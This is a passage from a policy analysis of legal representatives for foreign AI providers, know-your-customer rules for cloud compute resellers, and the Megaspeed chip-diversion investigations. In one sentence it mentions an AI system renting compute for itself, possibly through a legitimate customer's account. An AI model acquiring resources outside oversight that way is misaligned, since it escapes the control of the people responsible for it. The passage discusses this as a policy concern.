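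The three tasks do not include a general duty to give officials documents on request. A Korean official investigating a foreign model may therefore have to write to head office for anything outside those tasks. The agent's duties under Korea's privacy law are broader and include submitting materials to the authority, according to Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*.

The penalties are small. The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won for failing to appoint an agent, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, and the decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won, about $13,000. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.002 per cent of revenue. The fine does not rise for repeat offences, although 이수경 reads the flat rate as severe because a first offence gets no lighter treatment. The ministry is also generally deferring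 fines and investigations for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm.

### Degrees of liability

Under NIS2 and the Korean Act, the representative risks little. If a Korean agent breaks the law while carrying out its tasks, the law treats the breach as the foreign company's own, as Chambers notes in an English summary. This prevents the company from blaming its agent, but it leaves the authority with only the company to fine.

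Article 27 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many companies outside the EU that handle the personal data of people inside it to appoint a representative. The English High Court considered that role in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021). Rondon objected to a US company's profile of him in a database used to screen customers for links to crime. He sued the company's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, relying on a recital under which representatives "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company they represent breaks the rules. The judge struck out the claim. She accepted that a representative does more than pass on messages, since it keeps records and has to cooperate with regulators, but held that if lawmakers had wanted it to be liable for the company's breaches, they would have said so in the regulation's articles.

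The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had reached the same view in 2019. Its guidance limited a representative's direct liability to the representative's own duties, which are keeping a record of how the company uses data and giving information to the regulator. An earlier draft would have let regulators fine representatives for the company's breaches. Spain's data protection law still makes the representative and the company jointly liable, so a representative can face a different risk in Spain than in Ireland.

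*Article 99* of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on representatives who fail in their own duties for high-risk systems. *Article 101*, which covers general-purpose models, allows fines only on providers. A representative that ignored the AI Office's letters about such a model would therefore expose its client to a fine without facing one itself. Member states must penalise infringements by "operators", a term that includes representatives, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether a national authority could use that power against their representatives.

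Even where the fine exists, it may be small, because the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, rather than the higher, as it is for large companies. A specialist firm with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of €60,000, however large the provider it represents.

Two other EU laws make the representative liable alongside the company it represents. Under Article 13 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and hosting services, authorities can hold the legal representative liable for breaches of the Act and can still pursue the provider. The provider must give the representative enough powers and resources to cooperate quickly with authorities. Under Article 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, the representative is jointly and severally liable for a defective device if the foreign manufacturer has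 not met its obligations. An injured patient can then claim the whole sum from either of them.

| Law | Records the representative must hold | Liable for the representative's own failures | Liable for the provider's breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 26 | None listed | Left to national law | Provider |
| Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 36 | None listed | Provider | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 54 (general-purpose models) | Technical documentation | No fine on the representative in the Act's EU-level rules | Provider |
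| AI Act, Article 22 (high-risk systems) | Technical documentation, declaration, certificate | Representative | Provider |
| GDPR, Article 27 | Record of how the company uses data | Representative | Company; in Spain, both |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | None listed | Representative | Both |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 11 | Technical documentation, declaration, certificate | Representative | Both, for defective devices |

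### Who takes the job, and at what price

If a representative only receives letters, almost anyone can do the job and one firm can serve hundreds of clients. VeraSafe's *NIS 2 Representative Program* offers cloud and data centre companies a representative to act as a "point of contact" for authorities. The main cost is staff time, so competition should keep fees low.

A representative that is liable for its own duties has a reason to read each client's file, and it can control this risk by doing the work properly. Suppose it has a 1 in 200 chance each year of neglecting a client's file badly enough to be fined €60,000. The expected cost is €300 per client per year, which it can add to its fee.

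Now suppose the representative is liable alongside the provider and faces the same 1 in 200 chance of a €10 million claim. Its expected cost rises to €50,000 per client each year, and a single claim could bankrupt it. An independent representative would want a deposit, insurance and the right to inspect the provider's operations. The provider's promise to reimburse it would be worth less than its face value, because collecting the money abroad would be as hard for the representative as for the authority.

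Many law firms would refuse on those terms. A subsidiary of the provider might accept, since the group bears the loss either way. A company with no assets might also accept, because it has nothing to lose, whatever the size of the claim. Joint liability can therefore attract the representatives it was meant to exclude, unless the law also requires assets or insurance. It can also shut out honest small providers that have no subsidiary and cannot afford the fee.

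### Paper agents in South Korea

South Korea has required some foreign internet companies to appoint domestic agents since 2019, and by 2022 the weaknesses of this rule were plain. Seungjin Lee's *The Task Left by Meta and Google Controversy* reported that seven civic groups took a letter about Meta's privacy policy to the office of its agent in Seoul and found it closed. The agents of Google, Apple and Amazon had the same address as Meta's. Many agents had been set up hurriedly when the rule began, and some appeared to have no employees. When the privacy regulator investigated how online companies collected personal data, a law firm answered for Meta and the agent took no part.

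The National Assembly responded in June 2022 by amending the Telecommunications Business Act. A foreign company with a Korean subsidiary now has to choose its agent from among its Korean companies. CYRILLA's text of the *Telecommunications Business Act* also covers a Korean company that the foreign company has dominant influence over but did not found, so the foreign company cannot avoid the rule by having someone else set up the Korean one.

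A subsidiary usually has an office and staff, so there is someone to contact, but it may not have the power to make decisions. In the disputes of 2022, the Korean subsidiaries of the large platforms told critics that they "have no authority" and that head office made all the decisions. The rule also changes nothing for companies without a Korean subsidiary, and it gives companies that dislike regulation a reason not to set one up.

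The privacy law adopted the subsidiary rule in October 2025. Son (2026), reporting for DigitalToday, writes that the privacy regulator had advised 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to switch to their Korean subsidiaries by 2 April 2026. OpenAI updated its privacy policy on 1 April.

The AI Basic Act did not follow suit, since it lets anyone with an address or office in Korea be an agent, according to 이수경. Before it took effect, *쿠팡처럼 외국 빅테크만 빠져나갈라… AI기본법 역차별 우려* (곽, 2026) reported predictions that the agents would be little more than a contact window for head office. The immediate problem was that most companies did not report an agent at all. Only Anthropic had done so in the spring, and *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이나연, 2026) found that this was still the case in August, when the ministry was planning to press the others. Anthropic named its Korean company, represented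 by a legal executive from Anthropic's headquarters. That may be a good way to combine a local address with real authority, although nobody has yet tested it in a serious dispute.

OpenAI met the privacy law's deadline by a day but had not filed under the AI Act four months later. The deferred fines are one plausible explanation. Another, which a ministry official gave Son, is that companies were still deciding how much authority to give their agents, and worried more about international law and the effect on their contracts than about the penalty. If the official is right, a larger fine alone would lead more companies to appoint agents, but not necessarily to give them the power to act.

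OpenAI may soon need another representative in Korea. On 18 November 2026, the Fair Trade Commission issued guidelines requiring large overseas platforms to appoint representatives under the country's e-commerce law by 21 January 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). Companies that fail to do so may face an immediate investigation. If a company names different representatives under the privacy, AI and e-commerce laws, each can say that another is responsible for answering a question. Korea could avoid this by requiring one representative for all three laws.

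### Telling a working representative from a mailbox

An authority can test a representative by sending a request before it urgently needs an answer. It might ask for the technical documentation within 72 hours, the limit NIS2 already sets for answering requests about the holders of domain names. That deadline is fair because the representative should already have the documentation. Logs held by a host in another country may take longer, but the representative should at least be able to say within 72 hours who holds them.

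Second, the official should check that the representative has authority to act. The mandate should state which orders the representative can carry out without asking head office, and name the person at the provider who would carry out the rest. The official can test this easily by telephoning the representative, asking to have one test account suspended, and measuring how long it takes. A subsidiary that replies that it has no authority fails the test, even if it has a large staff.

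If the law makes the representative liable for anything, the authority should compare the largest possible fine or claim with the representative's accounts and insurance to see whether it could pay. This check is unnecessary for a representative that only receives letters. A local subsidiary may own very little, in which case the parent could deposit money or provide a bank guarantee.

The number of clients is easy to overlook because most representatives have little to do in a normal month. But one problem can affect many clients at once, such as when attackers find a flaw in software those clients all use. If a firm has three qualified employees and 300 clients, and each client's case takes one employee a day, the last client waits 100 working days. Regulators could require representatives to disclose how many clients they represent and how many people do the work.

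The affiliate in the invented chain could appoint either a law firm in country D or its reseller there. The law firm would probably produce the documentation on time, but it could not suspend an account. The reseller could suspend one within minutes, and it has a business to lose. However, if country D copied the AI Act's duty to resign, the reseller would have to report its own supplier to the authority and might lose the product it sells. The authority might do best to accept the reseller as representative and require the affiliate to deposit a copy of the documentation with someone else.

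## Identifying customers behind a reseller

Even a representative with all the powers it needs cannot name a customer whom nobody has identified. When a provider sells through a reseller, either the provider or the reseller has to identify each customer, keep the evidence and produce it when an authority asks. The most detailed design for this is a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 and seems never to have finalized.

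### The American proposal of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came out of two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added resellers and the training of large AI models. According to the proposal, hackers rent a server briefly and move to another when somebody notices them. If they rent through a foreign reseller that doesn't track its customers, investigators have trouble identifying them even with a court order.

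The rule would have applied to any US person offering infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. Its definition of the service covers whole machines rented to a single customer, so a firm leasing out 800 fixed servers could not claim to fall outside the rule, as it might under NIS2. But the department agreed with commenters that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider is not itself an American provider. A subsidiary might still count as a foreign reseller if it sells its parent's capacity, though probably not if it owns its machines. Large cloud companies could choose which affiliate owns the machines.

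The leasing firm in the hypothetical chain is not American, so the rule would not have applied to it. If the firm had instead rented the 800 chips from an American cloud company and resold the computing time to the affiliate, it would have been a foreign reseller, and the American company would have been responsible for the reseller's identity checks on customers.

### What the provider would have to do

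Each provider would write a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks, within certain minimum requirements. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, part of an archive of AI laws and policies, the provider would collect from every foreign customer:

- its name, including every name under which it trades
- its address, the country whose law it is formed under, and the places from which it will use the service
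- the names of its beneficial owners
- how it pays, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which it logs in, with the date and time of each access

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The department left out national identity numbers because commenters had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. The programme had to state when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. The draft allowed some use of an account while checks continued. This might give a hacker enough time, but it is of little help to someone who needs 800 chips for six months.

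American customers would be exempt from most of these checks, but only if all their beneficial owners were also American, so a foreign developer could not avoid the checks by forming a company in Delaware.

The proposal defines a beneficial owner as a person who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If five investors hold 20 per cent each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider has to work out who is in control. The definition has a larger gap for export controls, because it does not require the provider to identify the customer's ultimate parent, on which the US chip rules depend. If no single person controlled the developer in the covered country, its affiliate could truthfully name a local director as the person in control, and the parent might never appear in the provider's file. A version written today would need a separate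 field for the ultimate parent.

Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. That is long enough for investigating a recent cyberattack, but it is a short period for AI, where officials may want to know who trained a model that has been in circulation for three years. International standards require banks to keep records for at least five years.

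Once a year the provider would certify its programme to the department. On the form, it would list all its foreign resellers and give the number of its customers and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it had not verified, with a closing date for each of those accounts. The form does not require customers' names, so the government would receive only a summary and the companies would keep the files. Even the summary would have given the government new information, since the Bureau of Industry and Security could not say how many foreign resellers of American cloud services there were when it tried to estimate the cost of the rule. Only the providers had that information.

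### Reports of large training runs

When a foreign customer trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, the department would receive a report naming the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner. The report would also give the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. A customer that rented the same chips to run a finished model would not be reported, because the obligation covered only training.

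The department planned to set the size of a reportable model later. Biden's order had used an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in New York's RAISE Act. Training a model on the affiliate's 800 chips would have stayed well below that.

The proposal made the company that supplied the computing responsible, wherever the machines were. In one of its examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a colocation operator's data centre. The American company files the report, and the operator files nothing, which is sensible because it can see little of what runs on the machines.

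A foreign reseller would report to the provider within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it, and the provider would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller discovers in the second month that its customer is training a large model, the provider's deadline will have passed before the reseller reports. The provider's deadline should instead run from the day it receives the report.

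### When a reseller fails

Under the proposal, a provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own written identification programme that met the same standards for verification and records. The provider would have to tell the department before supplying a new foreign reseller, file an annual form for each one, and provide a copy of any reseller's programme within ten days of a request.

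If evidence showed that a reseller was not running its programme, or was making no honest effort to prevent attacks, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once the provider knew that the reseller had not corrected the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. The process for missing reports of training runs was less strict. The provider would notify the reseller, ask for proof that the problem had been fixed, and suspend the service if it received none.

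A provider will hesitate to give up a paying reseller, so the proposal relied on penalties. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 800 chips for a year costs about $14 million, so the penalty could reach $28 million. Wilful violations could also bring a prison sentence. The maximum civil penalty is far larger than South Korea's $13,000 fine for having no domestic agent, and it would fall on a company that American courts can reach.

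A provider that ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse could apply for exemption from the identity checks, for itself or for a particular reseller. The exemption did not cover reports of training runs, which required the customer's identity, so an exempt provider would still have had to identify its largest AI customers.

### Where the proposal stands

AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal when it collected the text in March 2025. By then Trump had returned to office and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reseller duties and the training reports. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, so they had a better chance of surviving.

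They had apparently gone no further by January 2026, when Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) drafted a House bill that would order the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The bill would have had little purpose if a rule already required this, so American providers probably still had no general duty to do so in December 2026. Export rules do require customer checks for certain chips.

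Gottheimer's draft would revive only part of the 2024 design. The department would have 180 days to write regulations. Providers would have to tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency when a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term taken from the tax code. The department would bar such customers if it found them using the service for cyberattacks. The draft's title refers to training AI models, but its text contains no compute threshold or duty to report training runs.

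The draft also leaves out resellers and beneficial owners. The department would have to tell Congress each year what percentage of cloud customers were specified foreign entities. If a reseller in Singapore had 500 customers, 50 of them specified foreign entities, a provider could count the reseller as a single customer based in Singapore, and the percentage would be too low. The department could fix this in the regulations, but the draft does not require it to.

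### Customer checks in the chip licensing rule

On 15 January 2026 the United States began reviewing licence applications case by case for exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Previously, it presumed it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to vouch for the people who will use the chips remotely after delivery, even though it may never meet them.

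The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and submit it with the application. The procedures must keep out military and intelligence users, among others. The exporter must also list any intended remote users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have an ultimate parent headquartered in one of them. The 2024 proposal lacked this field.

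If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer meets two conditions. The buyer must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to a user that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees, and must not give barred parties remote access to those models. The rule applies the same conditions to a user that itself sells computing, so it covers at least one reseller beyond the buyer.

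However, the list covers only intended users, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. A data centre that opens with ten customers may have a hundred a year later. BIS could add reporting conditions to each licence, but without them the list will soon be out of date. The exporter also relies on the buyer for its information, and the buyer has an incentive to give answers that help get the licence approved.

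These conditions cover only chips that go to China and Macau, so they don't apply to a data centre in a third country, such as the one in the invented chain. The remote access rule of November 2026 covers that case. Under it, chip suppliers are expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's own customer checks (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### The case for checking customers

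Egan and Heim argued for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a few months before the Commerce Department published its proposal. They saw a possible advantage in letting Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. A seller cannot take back exported chips, and a buyer can combine many of them into a larger machine. When customers rent compute instead, the provider can see how much each one uses and can cut off access.

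They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access, which they expected to cost American cloud companies and chip makers market share while China built up its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They recommended that the government:

- set a threshold, in total computing operations, above which checks apply, and revise it as training becomes more efficient
- tell providers what to collect, what to keep and which high-risk customers to report
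- build enough expertise in the Commerce Department to design and enforce the scheme together with industry
- persuade other countries to adopt similar rules

Egan and Heim expected benefits beyond export control. Officials would learn who was training the largest models, and therefore whom to ask about safety. They also noted that a provider that confirms its customer is a real legal entity can stop an AI system from renting compute for itself. This was a minor point in 2023 but has since become a more practical concern, though an identity check would not stop a system that used a legitimate customer's account.

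Egan and Heim's scheme differs from the 2024 proposal in its threshold. The proposal would have checked every foreign account, including free trials, because a hacker needs only a cheap server. Egan and Heim would have checked a few very large customers. Much of the industry's opposition was to broad checks like the proposal's, and is less persuasive against a scheme limited to very large customers.

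### Objections from industry

i2Coalition (2024), which speaks for hosting companies and other internet infrastructure firms, had "grave concerns" about the proposal. It expected harm to a wide range of companies, to users who value the privacy of their data, and in the end to American national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) shared the government's aim but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

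The department estimated the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the department did not know how many firms resell cloud services. The low figure is based on 25 providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although the department thought most of them sold no cloud capacity. Neither figure includes what foreign resellers would spend on their own programmes.

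Checking one new customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. The department assumed that each firm would have at most 1,000 new customers a year, which looks far too low for the four companies that dominate the market. But even 100,000 checks would cost a company only $3.9 million. In the high estimate, keeping the written programme up to date costs slightly more than checking customers. That estimate assumes three updates a year, and limiting every firm to one would save nearly $49 million.

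The cost of identity checks hardly matters for big AI customers. A customer paying $14 million a year for 800 chips can expect a few days of questions. The checks are a real burden for a small host with thousands of customers who each pay $10 a month. The department would allow an American reseller to adopt its supplier's programme, but this would help only some of these small hosts.

On privacy, Egan and Heim reply that a provider already has each customer's usage figures. That is true, but it does not address the owners' names and the log of every access that the 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep for years. The proposal would also have required them to protect the records and limit access to staff who needed them. A rule for AI could require fewer records. The parent company's name is much more useful than login times for identifying who is training a model.

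Earlier commenters had warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, particularly if the department used its proposed power to bar whole countries. Whether they are right depends on the product. A customer can move a small website to a European host in an afternoon, but one that needs hundreds of advanced chips has fewer places to go. Since November 2026, American rules have also applied to many of those chips in foreign data centres, so a foreign provider may have to ask its customers similar questions. Egan and Heim also saw the danger, so they wanted other governments to adopt the same standards.

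Commenters also doubted that identity checks catch anyone competent. A criminal with stolen documents may well pass them. But a false identity good enough to rent a $20 server is much harder to maintain through a contract worth millions that involves invoices, engineers and support calls.

### Three ways to share the work

Suppose that everyone accepts the checks. The provider and the reseller still have to settle who does them.

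The provider could check every customer itself, including those who buy through resellers. It would then apply one standard and could notice when the same customer buys through two resellers. But many cloud companies also sell directly, so resellers would often be handing their customer lists to a competitor. A reseller in the EU would also need a lawful basis for sending personal data to an American company.

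Banks have long used a compromise in which a third party checks the customer but the bank remains responsible for the result. Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, allows a bank to rely on a third party to identify a customer, establish the beneficial owner and learn the purpose of the account. The bank must obtain the identifying information immediately, make sure it can get copies of the documents without delay, and satisfy itself that somebody supervises the third party's checks. It must also consider the risks of the country where the third party is based, and must itself monitor the account afterwards.

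The 2024 proposal looks similar, but the American provider would receive the customer's name only if there was a large training run to report. Otherwise it would receive just the reseller's written programme and some annual figures. A bank under Recommendation 17 has the name from the first day. The condition about supervision is also difficult to apply to cloud resellers, because hardly any country has a regulator that inspects their customer checks, as many do for banks.

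In the third arrangement, the reseller alone is responsible. This is the cheapest for the provider, and it can work if the reseller is in the same country as the authority and sells only to users.

| Arrangement | Who has the user's name | Whom the authority can penalise | If the reseller sells to another reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider checks everyone | Provider | Provider | Provider must check the new reseller's customers too |
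| Provider relies on reseller (Recommendation 17) | Both | Provider | Provider must still be able to obtain the name |
| Reseller alone is responsible | Reseller | Reseller, if the authority can reach it | The name may be recorded nowhere the authority can reach |

The third arrangement fails when a broker in country E stands between the leasing firm and the affiliate. The leasing firm checks its customer, the broker, and finds a properly formed company with two local owners and a valid bank account. That is all the law of country B requires. Country E has no law on the matter, so the broker sells the time to the affiliate and keeps no records. An official in country B who asks who used the 800 chips gets only the broker's name. She cannot fine the leasing firm, because it broke no rule, and she has no power over the broker.

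If the American cloud company had stayed responsible, it would have had to name the affiliate or pay a penalty. That would have given it good reason to forbid the leasing firm from selling to brokers, or to require the names of the brokers' customers.

The 2024 proposal does not make clear whether the broker counts as a foreign reseller. The notice describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account with a US provider, which the broker does not have. The regulation's definition omits the words "with a US provider" and so might include the broker. The 2021 order refers to identifying lessees and sub-lessees, so the department may have meant to cover the whole chain, but a $28 million penalty should not depend on a guess about what it meant.

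Honest resellers lose information as well. If each reseller in a chain can correctly name 90 per cent of its customers, and the errors are independent, a chain of two can name 81 per cent of end users and a chain of three about 73 per cent. For large rentals, the safest course is for the reseller to send the user's name to the provider at the start. For smaller accounts, the reseller could keep the names on file, as long as the provider occasionally requests a sample to check that the reseller can produce them.

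### How delegated checks have performed

Since 2022 the United Kingdom has required foreign companies that own land there to declare their beneficial owners in the Register of Overseas Entities. A supervised professional in the UK, such as a lawyer or accountant, must verify the details first. In 2023 researchers from the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick compared the register with land records covering about 152,000 properties. For about 109,000 of them, roughly seven in ten, essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public. In 87 per cent of those cases the cause was the design of the rules, such as their treatment of trusts, rather than companies breaking them.

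The researchers measured what the public could find out. Officials could see more, and the result does not give an error rate for the lawyers and accountants. Legal definitions matter for compute as they do for land. If the law lets a trustee be named as the owner, an honest check may stop at the trustee, just as a check on a cloud account stops at the reseller if the law lets a reseller be named as the customer. The compute case is worse in one respect, because a cloud account can close overnight, whereas land stays where it is while officials look for the owner.

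Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became known as the Panama Papers in 2016, formed companies for banks, lawyers and accountants around the world. These intermediaries dealt with the real owners, and the firm relied on them to know who the owners were. The files showed that the firm could identify the owners of 204 of its 14,086 companies in the Seychelles, or 1.4 per cent.

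The firm had a reason not to ask, so its record alone can't predict how cloud resellers in general will behave. Its companies also needed very little contact with their owners, while a compute customer logs in, pays monthly and complains when a machine breaks, so even a careless reseller will know something about it. But the firm's intermediaries were supposed to have the owners' names, and the figure shows how badly such an arrangement can fail when nobody tests it. A provider that has a reseller's written programme on file but has never asked for a customer's name is in much the same position.

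The Funnull case is the most relevant because it involves cloud services. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, for supplying infrastructure to hundreds of thousands of fraudulent investment websites, whose US victims had reported losing more than $200 million. According to the Treasury, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals. Silent Push, a security firm, had earlier counted more than 1,200 addresses rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The providers shut most of them down, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones.

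This is the pattern the Commerce Department had described in 2024, and it happened at companies with large security teams. The case does not show how many resellers behave this way, or whether the providers knew that Funnull was reselling. It is only partly applicable to AI training. An IP address costs little and a criminal can replace it within minutes, whereas a training run needs many connected chips for weeks, and moving it to another provider is slow and expensive. A provider therefore has more time to ask questions before a large AI rental begins, and more leverage afterwards. Running a finished model is closer to Funnull's business. A reseller could spread that work over a hundred rented servers with eight chips each, in several names, and replace any that a provider shut down.

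## Recognising when an intermediary conceals the real user

Investigators can be just as unsure who the user is when the purchase is much larger than the cheap internet addresses Funnull dealt in. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Authorities in several countries are still trying to find out where the chips went. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by late November 2026 no authority had announced charges against it.

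### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore unit of a Chinese video game business. In March 2023 it adopted the name Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is also the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed weeks earlier, became the sole owner. According to the Indonesian news report *Siapakah Megaspeed?*, both companies' filings listed the same director and the same secretary, and no other officers.

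Huang stopped being a director in November 2023. Yet Singapore's home affairs ministry describes her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller when police investigated the company in 2025, and Megaspeed says she left only in August of that year. Police later gave her a stern warning for supplying inaccurate information that played down her role. Anyone who consulted the filings in early 2025 would have found a correctly named director and no trace of the person whom investigators thought was in charge. (Most of the later news coverage concerned her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, which does not help to establish who used the chips.)

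Megaspeed told Nvidia that its anchor customer was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and in November 2023 Nvidia admitted Megaspeed to a partner programme that gives priority access to new chips. The Wall Street Journal reported both facts in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling Nvidia chips to China*. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* reports that by mid-2024 Megaspeed had committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia processors within a year.

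Much of the hardware went to Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix in Malaysia received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology that US rules bar from China, according to a New York Times count of trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). Speedmatrix put its servers in rented data centre space, which the New York Times alleges included the YTL site in Johor. A second Malaysian subsidiary, MSFusion, was buying land for its own data centre. An Indonesian subsidiary dates from May 2024 and imported H100 processors, according to shipping records reviewed by Reuters and cited in NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

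Some of the money reportedly came from the customer. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in South-east Asia, according to a Reuters source cited in NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's $4.2 Bn Deal Lands Its Singapore Unit On US Blacklist*. Speedmatrix pledged its business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report cited in Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

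### The investigations

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the Commerce and Justice departments' joint statement of 16 November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore alongside local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

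The joint statement does not explain why Nvidia stopped selling or whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former US export control official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also raised the question of subsidiaries and said Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The Indonesian shipping records give him some support, since they run into 2026 and list a subsidiary of the server builder Gigabyte among the suppliers, but some of those deliveries may have filled older orders. Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia, so a buyer it refuses can still try a server builder or distributor that does not apply the same ban.

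Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the companies had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police suspect the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Huang had committed an offence over those declarations, and the ministry blamed this partly on how little information had arrived from abroad. Megaspeed and six people remain under investigation.

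Prosecutors in Singapore have also charged Li Ming, a Chinese businessman, with fraud. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that they allege he told a server supplier in 2023 that the end user would be a company named Luxuriate Your Life. The charges do not name Megaspeed. Li's link to Megaspeed comes from unnamed people who told the Wall Street Journal that he took part in its major decisions. His lawyers declined to comment.

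In December 2025, Megaspeed announced that bodies including Malaysia's trade ministry, BIS and Nvidia had visited its sites and found no evidence of illicit chip transfers. The ministry replied in November 2026 that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were routine monitoring, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The ministry is now working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. Importing the chips needed no permit, so customs papers may be the only official record of what arrived.

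The most striking allegation comes from Indonesia, and it has the weakest support. At the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, and no chips. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) cites an unnamed Indonesian official who said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks do not establish this, because the subsidiary might have installed the chips elsewhere or never received them, and one anonymous official's account is not enough to rule out either possibility.

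### The blacklisting

On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies to its Entity List, the US trade blacklist: Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, the Indonesian and Thai subsidiaries, and Alibaba's Apex. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would be involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. The listing is a judgement about risk, and BIS can list a foreign company that has broken no US law, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in 2025. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and plans to contest it.

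BIS listed the Indonesian subsidiary under Malaysia. The Malaysian ministry said it had no record of such a company operating there, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). This small error matters to a supplier who screens customers by name and country.

A more serious objection, from McGuire, is that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so the listing may miss chips made outside the United States. In a post quoted in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he concluded that the listing has "ZERO effect", which is probably too strong. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* reports that a separate rule that month added licence requirements for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia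 and Thailand. Malaysia also advised its data centres to refuse all seven companies, and The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports a Malaysian banker saying that his institution would not want to finance a listed company.

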